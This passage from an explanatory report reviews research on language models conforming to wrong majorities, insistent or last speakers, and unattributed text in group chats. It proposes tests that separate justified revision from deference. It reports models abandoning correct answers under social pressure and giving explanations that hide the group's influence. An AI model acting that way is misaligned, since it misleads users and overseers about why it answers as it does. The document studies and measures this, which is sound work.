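Weng and colleagues call all of these conformity rates, but the last column shows something closer to distrust. It covers questions the model would have answered correctly alone but got wrong even though the group gave the right answer. A bad track record justifies giving a speaker less weight, but not rejecting an answer the model can work out for itself.

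The size of the majority usually mattered. In the version where the agents had a bad record, Llama 3 70B's error rate on questions it could answer alone was 69.9% when all six agents agreed and 32.6% when only three did. But in one of the versions with earlier rounds, a single dissenter among the six raised Qwen2 72B's error rate from about 30% to 39.9%.

Asking a model why it changed its answer can't replace testing whether it follows the majority. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain cases in which they had moved toward the group or away from their own correct answer. The explanations acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases for Llama 3 70B, but in only 7 of 260 for Qwen2 72B.

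### Measuring a shift instead of a single answer

A model can move a long way toward a group without changing the answer it gives most often. Suppose it would answer "closed" in 55 of 100 conversations without the friends' messages and in 95 of 100 with them. Comparing one conversation of each kind would often show no change. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, therefore asked each question 100 times without a group and 100 times with each group size.

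The researchers tested six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on ten sentences with a missing word, such as one about the "______ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled in the blanks freely, to show which words it preferred. It then chose among four options, including two words the researchers wanted to compare. In the group version, 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked whichever of those two words the model chose less often when alone.

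| Word the group chose, when the alternative was the model's favourite | Average shift toward it with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word the model had written in at least 5% of its free answers | 49 points |
| A word it had never written, with nearly the same meaning as its favourite | 30 points |
| A word it had never written, with partly the same meaning | 24 points |
| A word it had never written, with a different meaning | 0 points |

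One participant shifted the models by 22 points toward a word they sometimes wrote themselves. The shift grew as the number of participants rose to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. With ten participants, the shift toward such words ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Current models therefore still follow groups, but mainly toward answers they already find plausible. A model that weighed evidence properly would show a similar pattern. Evidence that multiplies the odds by 17 raises a probability of 50% to 94%, but a probability of 0.1% only to 1.7%. The levelling off after five participants could also be reasonable if the participants shared a source, though the prompt didn't say whether they did. Several words can fit the same blank, so the shifts measure how strongly the group affects the model, but not whether it makes the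 model less accurate.

### Whether the model responds to evidence or to the social setting

To separate informational from normative influence, Bito and colleagues had models vote on a fruit, and most models conformed more when the ballot carried names. They also varied whether the model would keep working with the other voters. Four of the six models conformed more with regular teammates than with people they would never meet again. Llama 3.1 70B couldn't conform any more, because it already voted with the others every time the ballot carried names.

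Past popularity also gave a speaker influence. Bito and colleagues added a history in which the group had backed one speaker's suggestions about a meeting time and a wall colour. Four models then adopted that speaker's choice of fruit more often than a newcomer's, although the earlier support is weak evidence about fruit. Shirt colour is no evidence at all, but when a different speaker wore the same colour shirt as the popular one, three models followed that speaker more often, one followed them less often, and two never followed them.

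The two kinds of influence may also work differently inside a model. In Llama 3.1 70B, Bito et al. compared the internal change caused by naming the ballot with that caused by stating that the colleagues had seen the room. The two changes pointed in different directions in roughly the first 25 layers, the steps in which the model processes text. This analysis is preliminary and covers one model.

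Soffer and colleagues used group labels to vary the social setting. They gave 12 open-weight models questions from nine tasks, including science exams, logic puzzles and the line task. Seven scripted participants all gave the same wrong letter without explanation. In some versions, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the participants to either the same group (the in-group) or "Group Green" (the out-group). Other versions divided the participants by model family, or into AI assistants and humans.

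| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model explains its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with no group label | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group, average of the three divisions | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group, average of the three divisions | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Out-group: the other colour | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Out-group: another model family | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| Out-group: humans | 11.8% | 7.4% |

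A group's colour provides no information about who is right, so a model that weighed only evidence would ignore it. The models reacted to labels in the same direction as people, though less strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues cite, human conformity was 58% with an in-group and 8% with an out-group. Conforming less with an out-group helped the models in this test only because the groups were always wrong. If Group Green had been right, the same habit could have made the models reject correct answers.

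Asking for reasoning halved the conformity rate for unlabelled participants, and the average effects of the group labels were no longer statistically significant. Each model also tended to conform most on the tasks that other models found hardest. The conformity rate was above Asch's 32% in 14 combinations of model and task, and in half of these the model alone had answered fewer than 48.5% of the questions correctly.

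Lucky guesses may explain part of this. Soffer and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so asking the same question again would repeat a lucky guess. With that setting, the repeated question should list the options in a different order.

### Whether one dissenter helps

One ally made a large difference to Asch's participants, but not to the models that Soffer and colleagues tested. With no group labels, average conformity was 14.1% with one correct participant among the seven, compared with 13.3% without one. A correct ally from the majority's group didn't reduce conformity either. When the majority came from the model's in-group and the ally from the out-group, conformity rose from 16.7% to 21.4%.

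These averages don't show that large and small models behaved differently. With one unlabelled ally, the four largest models all conformed slightly less, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, while five smaller ones conformed more. When answering immediately, the smaller models mostly stuck with the wrong answer until its supporters lost their majority. This resembles the collapse in accuracy when three of five peers are wrong, described in the next section.

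Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found a much stronger effect in *Not Just RLHF*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly and confidently on its own. Three other named models then argued for the same wrong answer. They measured yield, the share of questions on which Llama switched to the wrong answer. In one version, they replaced one of the three models with a dissenter that argued for the right answer.

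| Role that carried the other models' messages | All three wrong | One argues for the right answer | One gives only the right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 75.75% | 5.25% | 13.25% |
| Assistant | 97.75% | 24.50% | 34.75% |
| Tool (text that an outside program returns) | 97.75% | 44.25% | 55.25% |

The arguing dissenter cut yield by 54 to 73 percentage points. A dissenter who only disagreed and named the right letter still had about 80% to 90% of that effect, as the last column shows. The conflict with the other study therefore can't be explained by its ally giving only a letter and no reasons. Under the assistant and tool roles, a dissenter who gave deliberately poor reasons reduced yield less than one who gave none.

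The majority's reasons mattered more. Under the user role, yield fell from 75.75% to 30.25% when the three wrong models gave deliberately weak arguments. In the study by Soffer and colleagues, the majority gave no arguments and average conformity started at only 13.3%, so an ally could have lowered it by at most 13.3 percentage points.

Kumarappan and Mujoo also ended the messages with a statement that all three models agreed. When the three speakers were anonymous, adding a statement like this raised yield from 35.75% to 81%. The statement is false once someone dissents, so a prompt that dropped it would reduce yield even if the model ignored the dissenter. But yield with an arguing dissenter was 5.25%, far below the 35.75% without the statement, so dropping it can't explain the whole reduction.

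Group size doesn't explain it either. One dissenter is a larger share of three speakers than of seven, but a single correct speaker in a group of six still lowered yield from 78% to 20% under the user role.

The method of measurement probably explains some of the gap. Kumarappan and Mujoo ended each prompt with the opening words of an answer, so that the model had to produce a letter next, and they calculated yield from its internal state instead of its written answer. One dissenter in a group of four reduced yield from 68% to 36% without those opening words and from 80% to 13% with them, a drop about twice as large.

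Models may also differ in how they respond to an ally. Qwen2.5 7B conformed 9.6 points more with an ally in the study by Soffer and colleagues, and its larger predecessor Qwen2 72B also reacted badly to a dissenter in BenchForm. Kumarappan and Mujoo ran their dissenter tests on Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the 12 models Soffer and colleagues tested. Researchers could therefore give it both sets of prompts and change one feature at a time. Until someone does, a developer shouldn't assume that one correct person in a chat will keep the model from following a wrong majority.

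When three speakers were wrong and one was right, the model followed the majority 12.75% of the time if the messages were in the user role, 60.25% in the assistant role and 76.75% in the tool role. A company that switches to fetching a group's messages through a tool could therefore make the same model much more likely to follow the majority.

### Where in the model the pressure acts

Many researchers blame sycophancy on reinforcement learning from human feedback, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested this explanation by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that had gone through further training. Across four model families and three kinds of group pressure, the base model yielded at least as often as the further-trained version in 10 of 12 comparisons on questions that both versions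 knew.

The further training often reduced the problem. Under the assistant role, yield for Qwen2.5 7B was 92% in the base model and 37.9% in the trained one. Both exceptions were for Mistral 7B. A base model may follow the group because, in ordinary text, when several people agree on an answer, the next person often repeats it. Removing human feedback from training would therefore not remove conformity.

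Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where the group's messages take effect. They ran Llama 3.1 8B once with the question alone and once with the group's messages. They then copied the model's internal state from the first run into the second at one of its 32 layers, and checked whether the right answer became likely again.

Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, because information from the group's messages still entered at later layers. Copying it at layer 14 began to restore the probability of the right answer, and copying it at layer 18 or later restored about 97% of the lost probability. The group's influence must therefore enter mostly between these layers. It came through attention, the part of the network that carries information from one place in the text to another. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern.

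The group's pressure seemed mainly to weaken activity in the model that normally accompanies reasoning about such questions. When the researchers reset the features that the group had weakened, the probability of the wrong answer fell by 15.6 percentage points, compared with only 2.3 points when they reset the features that the group had strengthened. But resetting the weakened features raised the probability of the right answer by just 1.8 points, because most of the difference went to other wrong answers.

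### What is still unknown about human users

Most of the scripted speakers in these experiments are AI agents or unnamed "participants". The friends in the museum chat are human users whom the assistant is serving. A model could give them more weight than it gives other agents because its training rewards it for pleasing users, or less because it has learned that users make mistakes.

The evidence is mixed. Soffer and colleagues found almost the same conformity to participants labelled as human (11.8%) as to unlabelled ones (13.3%), but models may assume that unlabelled participants are human anyway. Kumarappan and Mujoo compared the three arguing models with a single user who aggressively insisted on the wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B yielded to the user on 44% of questions and to the three models on 75.75%. Gemma 2 9B showed the opposite pattern, yielding to the user on 51.4% and to the models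 on 15.2%. A low conformity score with other AI agents may therefore be a poor guide to how a model treats the people it works for.

Real users also write differently from scripted speakers. They hedge, say how they know something, joke and reply to each other, and they may object when the assistant disagrees. The participants in the test by Soffer and colleagues each gave a single letter and never replied.

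A developer could test whether the assistant follows the majority by using group chats written by people. In each chat, three users would agree on a wrong answer and one of them would ask the assistant to settle the matter, with every message under the user role. The developer would then run the same chats with labels that present the three speakers as AI agents, keeping the wording and the speaker who asks the same. The difference in how often the assistant gives the wrong answer would measure how much more, or less, it follows a majority of people than a majority of AI agents.

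## Testing whether the most insistent or the most recent speaker wins

In the museum chat, three people disagree with Dan. He answers each of them, so he ends up posting four times that the museum is open. His messages are also longer than theirs because he has to explain himself, and he posts last because the others give up. If the assistant then answers "open", it may have accepted his reasons, but it may also have reacted to how often, how much or how recently he wrote.

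Old chat logs can't show whether an assistant sided with someone for insisting, writing the most or speaking last, because an outnumbered person tends to do all three. A developer who searched the logs for chats that the last speaker won would find many in which that speaker had also written the most. With scripted chats, the developer can change one of these features and hold the others fixed.

### What insistence and timing are worth as evidence

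People can insist by repeating a claim, by arguing for it at length, or by pressing the assistant again after it has answered.

Repeating a claim adds no evidence. Suppose Dan and the three friends who disagree with him are each independently right 60% of the time. With an even prior, their claims put the odds of "open" at 1.5/3.375, a probability of 31%. If the assistant counted each of Dan's four messages as a separate claim, the odds would be 1.5⁴/1.5³ = 1.5, and the probability would rise to 60%. A repeat can mean a little more if something has happened in between. If Carla posts a link to the timetable and Dan still says "open", he has probably seen the link and kept his view, though he might do that out of stubbornness.

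A longer message adds evidence if it contains reasons. "I was there last Monday, and the man at the desk said they open every day in summer" includes two details that someone could check, while "Definitely, one hundred percent, trust me on this" includes none. The same applies when Dan presses the assistant after it has answered "probably closed". If he writes "you're wrong, it's open", he is repeating a claim the assistant has already counted, but if he posts a photo of last Monday's ticket, the assistant should reconsider.

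Speaking last is different from all of these. If Carla writes "closed" and later "sorry, open", her second message replaces her first. If Dan writes "open" after Carla's "closed", he disagrees with her claim but doesn't replace it. A late speaker may also have read the other messages first. As with cascades, that makes agreement weaker evidence and can make disagreement stronger evidence.

### A wrong answer with no speaker

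A model that repeats Dan's answer may be responding to the words "the museum is open" rather than to Dan. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this by removing the speaker. They asked six small open models multiple-choice questions from seven datasets. After each answer, they inserted six lines that all gave whichever wrong option the model had rated most likely, then asked again.

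In the version without a speaker, each line was just "The answer is B", under a heading noting that this text had appeared before the final answer. Other versions attributed the lines to numbered people, named people who sounded fairly sure, or a panel of expert professors. The table gives the share of right answers that the models abandoned.

| What the model saw before answering again | Right answers abandoned |
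|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six lines naming an option that didn't exist | 15.2% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to review the question | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six named people | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from six experts | 79.4% |

Hu and Qu found that the expert panel raised the rate at which models abandoned right answers by 69 points more than a request to double-check did, but the same text with no speaker produced all but 12.9 points of that difference. Without the no-speaker test, they would have credited the whole difference to the experts. Attributing the lines to numbered people instead of no speaker lowered the average rate, although it raised the rate for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 91.8% to 60.9%.

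Exact wording hardly mattered, because six paraphrases of the wrong answer had nearly the same effect (65.9%) as six identical lines. Whether the text looked like evidence mattered more. In a smaller test on two of the models, the lines flipped 98.9% of right answers when a short prefix attributed them to a retrieved reference. They still flipped 52.0% when the prefix called them an unrelated random string, although text with that label should have been ignored.

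### Whether repetition helps

Hu and Qu also varied the number of lines, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two of the datasets. They either repeated one line without a speaker or gave each line to a different named speaker.

| Right answers abandoned after | One line | Two lines | Three lines | Six lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same line each time, no speaker | 91.6% | 83.0% | 81.4% | 74.7% |
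| A different named speaker for each line | 51.3% | 67.2% | 68.6% | 62.7% |

A single line without a speaker was far more persuasive than one attributed to a named person. The models may have treated "The answer is B" as something like an answer key, and "Alice: The answer is B" as one person's opinion. Repeating the unattributed line made it less persuasive, perhaps because six identical lines look like a glitch or a trick.

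That seems reassuring about Dan, but Hu and Qu didn't test his case, in which one named person repeats a claim. Repetition from a single source did sway models in the tests by Schuster and colleagues, and Metales and colleagues found that it swayed Phi-4 but not Llama 3.2 3B. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the repeated text looks.

There are other reasons not to apply the 66.5% directly to a group chat. The six models have only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than current assistants. The largest of the three Qwen models was the most easily swayed, so size doesn't guarantee resistance, but we can't extrapolate from models this small to current frontier models. Hu and Qu also read each answer from the model's probabilities for the option letters, so the models had no chance to reason before answering.

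Some of the flips may be due to confusion rather than persuasion. When all six lines gave the right answer, the models still abandoned it 25.7% of the time, somewhat more than after six neutral reminders. When the researchers hid the options and let two models answer in their own words, inserting the wrong answer without naming a speaker flipped 75.4% of right answers. A request to double-check already flipped about 49%, so the inserted text accounted for the other 26.5 points.

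The models' explanations were little help in finding the cause. When Hu and Qu asked the models to justify flips that had occurred without a speaker, 95% of the explanations gave reasons related to the question itself, and only 1.4% mentioned that the model had reconsidered. The models also gave their new answers an average probability of 0.92, so a developer can't catch these errors by looking for low confidence.

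Any test of insistence should include a version with no speaker. If the assistant answers "open" as often when the line is pasted in without a speaker as when Dan sends it, it is reacting to the text, so making Dan less insistent won't help.

### One long argument among five

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the answers and reasons of five other models and asked it to make the final decision. They secretly told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer, and shuffled the order of the opinions to cancel out any effect of position.

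Accuracy usually fell only slightly with one or two wrong peers, but it fell sharply once three of the five were wrong. Some questions came from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and gave too little information to answer, so the right answer was that nobody could tell. On such questions about gender, GPT-4o scored 96.3% with two wrong peers, 82.7% with three, 38.3% with four and 16.7% with five. The reasoning model o4-mini, answering similar questions about race, fell from 98.6% with two to 66.8% with three. Both models had almost perfect scores when all their peers were right, so they could have ignored the majority.

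To test the effect of length, Ko and colleagues varied a single wrong peer's response from one sentence to three paragraphs. The next table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B on BBQ questions whose text contains the answer.

| Wrong peer's argument | Approximate number of words | Accuracy, gender questions | Accuracy, race questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 56 | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Three sentences | 78 | 79.8% | 89.1% |
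| One paragraph | 112 | 77.2% | 86.0% |
| Five sentences | 118 | 77.5% | 86.5% |
| Three paragraphs | 254 | 71.9% | 81.2% |

The model scored about 10 points lower when the one wrong peer gave the longest argument than when it gave the shortest, even though the other four peers were right. In one example, a woman and a man had come to a crisis centre. The text said that the man was receiving counselling and that the woman was an experienced therapist who had been able to help. When asked who provides counselling, the model answered that there wasn't enough information, as the wrong peer had argued at length.

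This effect was much weaker elsewhere. When the text didn't contain the answer, three paragraphs lowered the same model's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On exam questions from MMLU-Pro, the loss was at most 1.7 points. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B lost 3 to 4 points on all the BBQ questions. A long message from one person therefore doesn't generally outweigh four others, but it can substantially reduce accuracy on some tasks.

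We also can't tell whether the length of the arguments or the reasons in them misled the model. Ko and colleagues told the wrong peers to be persuasive and allowed them to invent evidence, so a longer argument probably contained more invented evidence. A developer could separate the two effects by padding a one-sentence argument with empty phrases until it is as long as the three-paragraph one. If the padded argument works as well as the three-paragraph one, the model is responding to length. If only the three-paragraph one works, the model is instead too easily persuaded by bad reasons.

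### Pressure over several turns

The peers in these tests never replied to the model's final decision, whereas Dan can reply and may keep objecting until the assistant agrees. Philippe Laban and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that simply challenging a model with a question like "Are you sure?" can lower its accuracy.

SYCON-Bench, which Jiseung Hong and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models with a user who keeps pushing a view over several turns. It records how many turns pass before the model first gives in and how often it changes sides. The second number helps distinguish a model that gives in on the third turn and stays there from one that changes its answer with every message. Among the 17 models tested, larger models and those trained to reason resisted better, while the further training meant to make models helpful tended to make them give way more.

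That last result differs from what Kumarappan and Mujoo found under group pressure, where models without the further training usually yielded at least as often as models with it. The two results could both hold if training on human preferences teaches a model to please the person it is talking to, while the habit of following a group comes from ordinary text.

Long conversations also give a model more chances to abandon a right answer. If a model had an independent 10% chance of doing so each time someone asked again, it would have a 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% chance of doing so at least once in five requests. A developer would then see a 41% failure rate even if the user's insistence had no effect. A test of sustained pressure therefore needs a second set of conversations in which the user repeats the question neutrally the same number of times. The difference in failure rate between the two sets is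 the effect of the pressure.

In a third set of conversations, the user should present new, genuine evidence partway through. A model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score on the first two sets, but it would also disregard Dan's photo.

### Why order shouldn't matter when the evidence is fixed

The speakers' log-odds weights add up to the same total in any order, so it doesn't matter whether Dan speaks first or last. Order doesn't matter even if some of the speakers share a source. In that case, the assistant has to estimate how likely the whole set of claims is if the museum is open and if it is closed, and neither probability depends on the order in which the assistant reads the claims.

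This argument depends on the claims staying the same. In a real chat, moving a message can change what it means. "Sorry, I was wrong" makes no sense as an opening message, and "same here" depends on what came before. Facts can also change between messages, for example when a museum announces on Sunday that it will close the next day because of a strike.

To test for order effects, a developer needs messages that make equal sense in either order. "I think it's open" and "I think it's closed" work if they come from different people, neither refers to the other, and nothing shows when either person got their information. If swapping the messages changes the assistant's answer more often than rerunning the same chat does, their order is affecting its answers.

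### Whether the last claim wins

In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models on commonsense questions and school arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt could include a claim from the user, such as "The answer is bank, I assume", a claim from a document, or both. When it included both, they tested each order.

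They estimated how much each influence multiplied the odds of a right answer. For the user and the document, they compared a correct claim with no claim from that source. For the model's own knowledge, they compared questions it could answer alone with questions it couldn't. Each influence's share is its multiplier divided by the sum of all three. The table shows each influence's median share across the models.

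| Claim | Share when it came first | Share when it came last, next to the question |
|---|---|---|
| User's claim, commonsense | 19.9% | 29.1% |
| Document's claim, commonsense | 21.7% | 35.8% |
| User's claim, arithmetic | 16.6% | 28.1% |
| Document's claim, arithmetic | 19.9% | 38.0% |

Users and documents both had more influence when they came last. Most of the models gave documents more weight than users overall, but the order could reverse this. On commonsense questions, whichever claim came last had the larger median share.

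*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in seven open models. Each model had to predict whether a risk would be high or low from a series of measurements and a written summary that contradicted them. The models were generally more accurate when the correct source came second, and this effect was much larger when the summary was correct than when the numbers were. The Qwen3 models preferred the numbers in either position.

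But some models have the opposite tendency. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) measures whether models can tell trustworthy sources from untrustworthy ones. One task gave each model two documents that stated slightly different numbers, such as an encyclopedia article and a piece of fan fiction about the same invented government agency. The documents were mixed with irrelevant web pages, and the model was told to discard the less trustworthy sources. The paper compares each model's accuracy when the trustworthy document came before the other one and when it came after.

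Llama 3.3 70B favoured the earlier document. It was roughly 7 to 19 points more accurate when the trustworthy document came first, depending on the pair of sources. GPT-4o tended to favour the later document. It was 15 to 22 points more accurate when the trustworthy document came after a Reddit post rather than before it, though the difference was small or absent when the rival text had no known source. Gemma 3 27B and o3-mini showed no clear preference for either position with most pairs.

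The Llama result is surprising because Li and colleagues also tested Llama models. However, they reported medians for all 27 models, which could hide exceptions, and the tasks were different. Li and colleagues placed two short claims directly before the question, while Ahdritz and Kleiman used whole documents with unrelated pages around them, so the later document was not necessarily next to the question.

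The first document can also have more influence when a model writes a summary. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Ma asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write a short, neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, with no difference between the second and third positions.

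The effect was modest and statistically significant on only one of three measures. The other two measures checked for shared wording and factual consistency. The test covered only one model and one topic. Still, a developer might want to check for this effect if people ask the assistant to catch them up on an argument, because the summary could lean toward whoever started it.

Many models give extra weight to a claim just before the question. This is a concern in a group chat, where the latest claim often comes right before the request to settle the matter. But the last speaker does not always win, because the direction and size of the effect depend on the model and the task. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so a developer has to measure the effect in the model they use.

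### Position and date

The last claim in a prompt can be based on older information than an earlier claim. If Dan posts that he walked through the museum last Monday, and Ana then posts what she read on a 2023 web page, Ana's information is older even though she posted last. For opening hours, the date of the information matters more than the order of the messages.

Carletti and colleagues tested whether models use such dates. In one version, the measurements and the summary had explicit timestamps and covered different periods, and the newer source was always right. In another, both covered the same period, but either half of the measurements were missing or a note said that the observations behind the summary were incomplete or corrupted. The models followed the dates more consistently than these signs of unreliability.

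Following dates was the right strategy in this test, but it could mislead a model in a chat. A message's timestamp shows when someone wrote it, and a model that treats that time as the date of the evidence would trust Ana's old page over Dan's visit. Developers can check for this by timestamping every message and having some speakers also mention when they found out. They should include cases where the earlier message reports the more recent observation.

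A newer observation isn't always better. For example, an email from March is better evidence of what a landlord promised that month than someone's recollection in June.

### A test that crosses majority, repetition and final position

A developer can measure the effects of the majority, repetition and final position in a single experiment. It needs 200 questions with two possible answers each, one right and one wrong. The model should often, but not always, answer them correctly on its own, since its answers would be hard to change on questions it was certain about.

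For each question, the developer writes eight versions of a group chat among four people. In every version, three people support one answer and one person supports the other. One of the four posts their claim four times, and everyone else posts once, so each chat has seven messages. The versions cover every combination of three choices:

- whether the majority supports the right or the wrong answer
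- whether the person who repeats their claim supports the right or the wrong answer
- whether the final claim is for the right or the wrong answer.

Statisticians call this a crossed or factorial design. It requires 8 × 200 = 1,600 trials, each in a new conversation. The museum chat is the version in which the majority says "closed" and Dan disagrees, repeats his claim, and speaks last.

All the messages should use the same short wording and give no reasons. The developer should rotate the names among the roles, so that "Dan" isn't always in the minority, and shuffle the order of every message except the final one. A fifth person who has made no claim should ask the assistant for the answer, because if the last speaker asked, the assistant might favor that person's claim because they asked, not because they spoke last.

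The next table shows invented results for such a test.

| Majority supports | Repeated claim supports | Final claim supports | Model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 6% |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 14% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 20% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 30% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 42% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 34% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 46% |

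To find the effect of speaking last, the developer takes the average of the four rows in which the final claim is wrong (30.5%) and subtracts the average of the four in which it is right (19.5%), which gives 11 points. The majority is right in half the rows of each group, and so is the repeated claim, so neither can explain the difference. The same calculation gives 38 − 12 = 26 points for the majority and 27 − 23 = 4 points for repetition.

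A model that weighed the claims properly would show no effect of repetition or of speaking last. It could well favor the majority, because three people who found out separately provide better evidence than one. Whether a 26-point effect is too large depends on how reliable the speakers are and how sure the model was beforehand, so a developer who wants to judge this should state the speakers' reliability in the prompt.

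Each effect compares 800 trials with 800 others. If all the trials were independent, its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, would be at most

√(0.25/800 + 0.25/800) = 0.025, or 2.5 points.

An effect should be about twice its standard error before we rule out chance. The 11-point effect of speaking last is well above that threshold, but the 4-point effect of repetition is below it.

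The trials aren't independent, though, because the model answers each question eight times. If a question is hard, the model will probably get it wrong in several of the eight chats. The developer should therefore pair the results by question. For each question, they take the share of wrong answers in the four chats where the repeated claim is wrong and subtract the share in the other four. They average these 200 differences. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √200.

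If the standard deviation were 0.25, the standard error would be 0.25/14.1, or about 1.8 points, and the 4-point effect of repetition would be just large enough to rule out chance. Pairing usually reduces the error because a question's difficulty affects both halves of the comparison and cancels out. But if repetition works on some questions and backfires on others, the error can also be larger than 2.5 points, and that larger error is then the correct one.

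The design also shows whether one effect depends on another. In the invented results, speaking last adds 10 points when the majority is right and 12 when it is wrong. With independent trials, the standard error of the difference between these effects can be as large as 5 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. A developer who wants to know whether a late dissenter has special influence will need to test more questions.

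Because the final message is fixed, the first message comes slightly more often from the other side. A model that favours the last speaker could therefore look a little like one that tends to reject the first speaker's claim. The developer should record who spoke first and check whether that predicts the answer, especially since Llama 3.3 70B favoured earlier documents.

Two extra versions of each question show how much of the result depends on having speakers. In one, the developer asks the question again with no claims. In the other, the wrong answer appears without a speaker's name, as in the experiment by Hu and Qu. The two versions add 400 trials, for a total of 2,000.

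Message length needs a separate run, since adding it to the main design would double the number of conditions. Dan could post one sentence, the same sentence with 200 words of padding, or 200 words that include a reason someone could check. The assistant should give the first two messages equal weight and the third more.

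## Telling justified revision from deference

In most tests so far, the group is wrong and every changed answer counts against the model. A model could pass these tests by ignoring everyone, including people who offer good corrections. Developers therefore need to tell justified revision from deference, which here means moving toward someone's answer further than their evidence justifies.

Counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show whether the changes were justified. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations in which a user pushes back on an answer, then reran them without the user's pushback to see how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. On arithmetic questions, one frontier model redid the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

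How often a model changes its verdict also depends on the kind of pushback. On 240 moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but 4.7 points more often when the user mildly disputed the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. A single score would not show which kind of pushback changes a model's verdict more often.

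### The revision that the evidence warrants

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a revision by the support the model had for it at the time, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. Suppose Dan posts a photo of a museum notice that reads "Open every Monday", and the assistant changes its answer from "closed" to "open". If a burst pipe then keeps the museum shut on Monday, the revision was still justified, because nobody in the chat could have known about the pipe.

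Now suppose Dan only writes "trust me" for the fifth time, the assistant gives in, and the museum turns out to be open. The new answer is right only by luck, because the assistant would also have given in if Dan had been mistaken.

The standard also applies to how much the assistant changes its estimate. In the earlier museum calculation, Dan's claim alone raised the probability of "open" from 30% to 79%. An assistant that moves to 99% has picked the answer the evidence supports, but has given Dan's claim too much weight.

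Justified revisions make a model right more often over many questions, so an answer key is still useful, but it is a poor guide to whether any single revision was justified.

### Disagreement between equals

Sometimes nobody has new evidence. Ana posts a photo of a sign that reads "Closed Mondays except public holidays, October to April", and the friends want to go on a Monday in May. Ben thinks the museum closes every Monday apart from winter holidays. The assistant thinks the whole rule applies only in winter, so the museum will be open. Both have read the same words. Philosophers call two people peers if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different conclusions.

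On the equal weight view, when two equally reliable people disagree, each should think the other just as likely to be right. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for this view with the example of two equally good judges of horse races. Suppose one judge is 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After a hundred disagreements, this judge will believe that the other was wrong in about 70 of them and is therefore the worse judge, without having checked any results. An assistant that favoured its own answer in every dispute with an equally reliable user would likewise come to believe, without evidence, that the user was less reliable.

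In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) starts from the idea that being rational includes allowing for one's own mistakes in handling evidence. If two friends with equally good records split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different amounts, each has some reason to suspect that they made a mistake.

The equal weight view doesn't require people to take every answer seriously. If one friend calculates a share of $28 and the other says $280, the first can reasonably stay confident. Elga explains that your confidence should depend on the chance you would have given yourself, before doing the sum, of being right if you found the other person's answer absurd. A more serious worry is that the view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost any question that divides their well-informed friends, though Elga denies that it does.

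In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly (2011) objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence the peers were judging. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 30% likely, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 80%, which is then a reasonable belief however badly they misread the evidence.

On Kelly's total evidence view, peers who disagree should consider both the original evidence and how each of them reacted to it. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently calls it unsound. The mathematician should become a little less confident after the first rejection and much less confident once the whole profession has rejected the proof, even though it is valid. The opinions of enough peers can outweigh almost any original evidence.

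Steadfast views allow people to keep their opinion in at least some of these cases. On one version, whoever judged the evidence correctly can ignore the peer who didn't. Kelly rejects this because even people who judged it correctly can't be certain that they did. A milder version lets people give their own judgment some extra weight because it is theirs, but Elga's horse race example counts against this.

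### When the assistant knows more, or less

These views differ only on cases where people have the same evidence. Under all of them, an assistant should take Dan's visit to the museum into account, because the visit gave him evidence the assistant didn't have.

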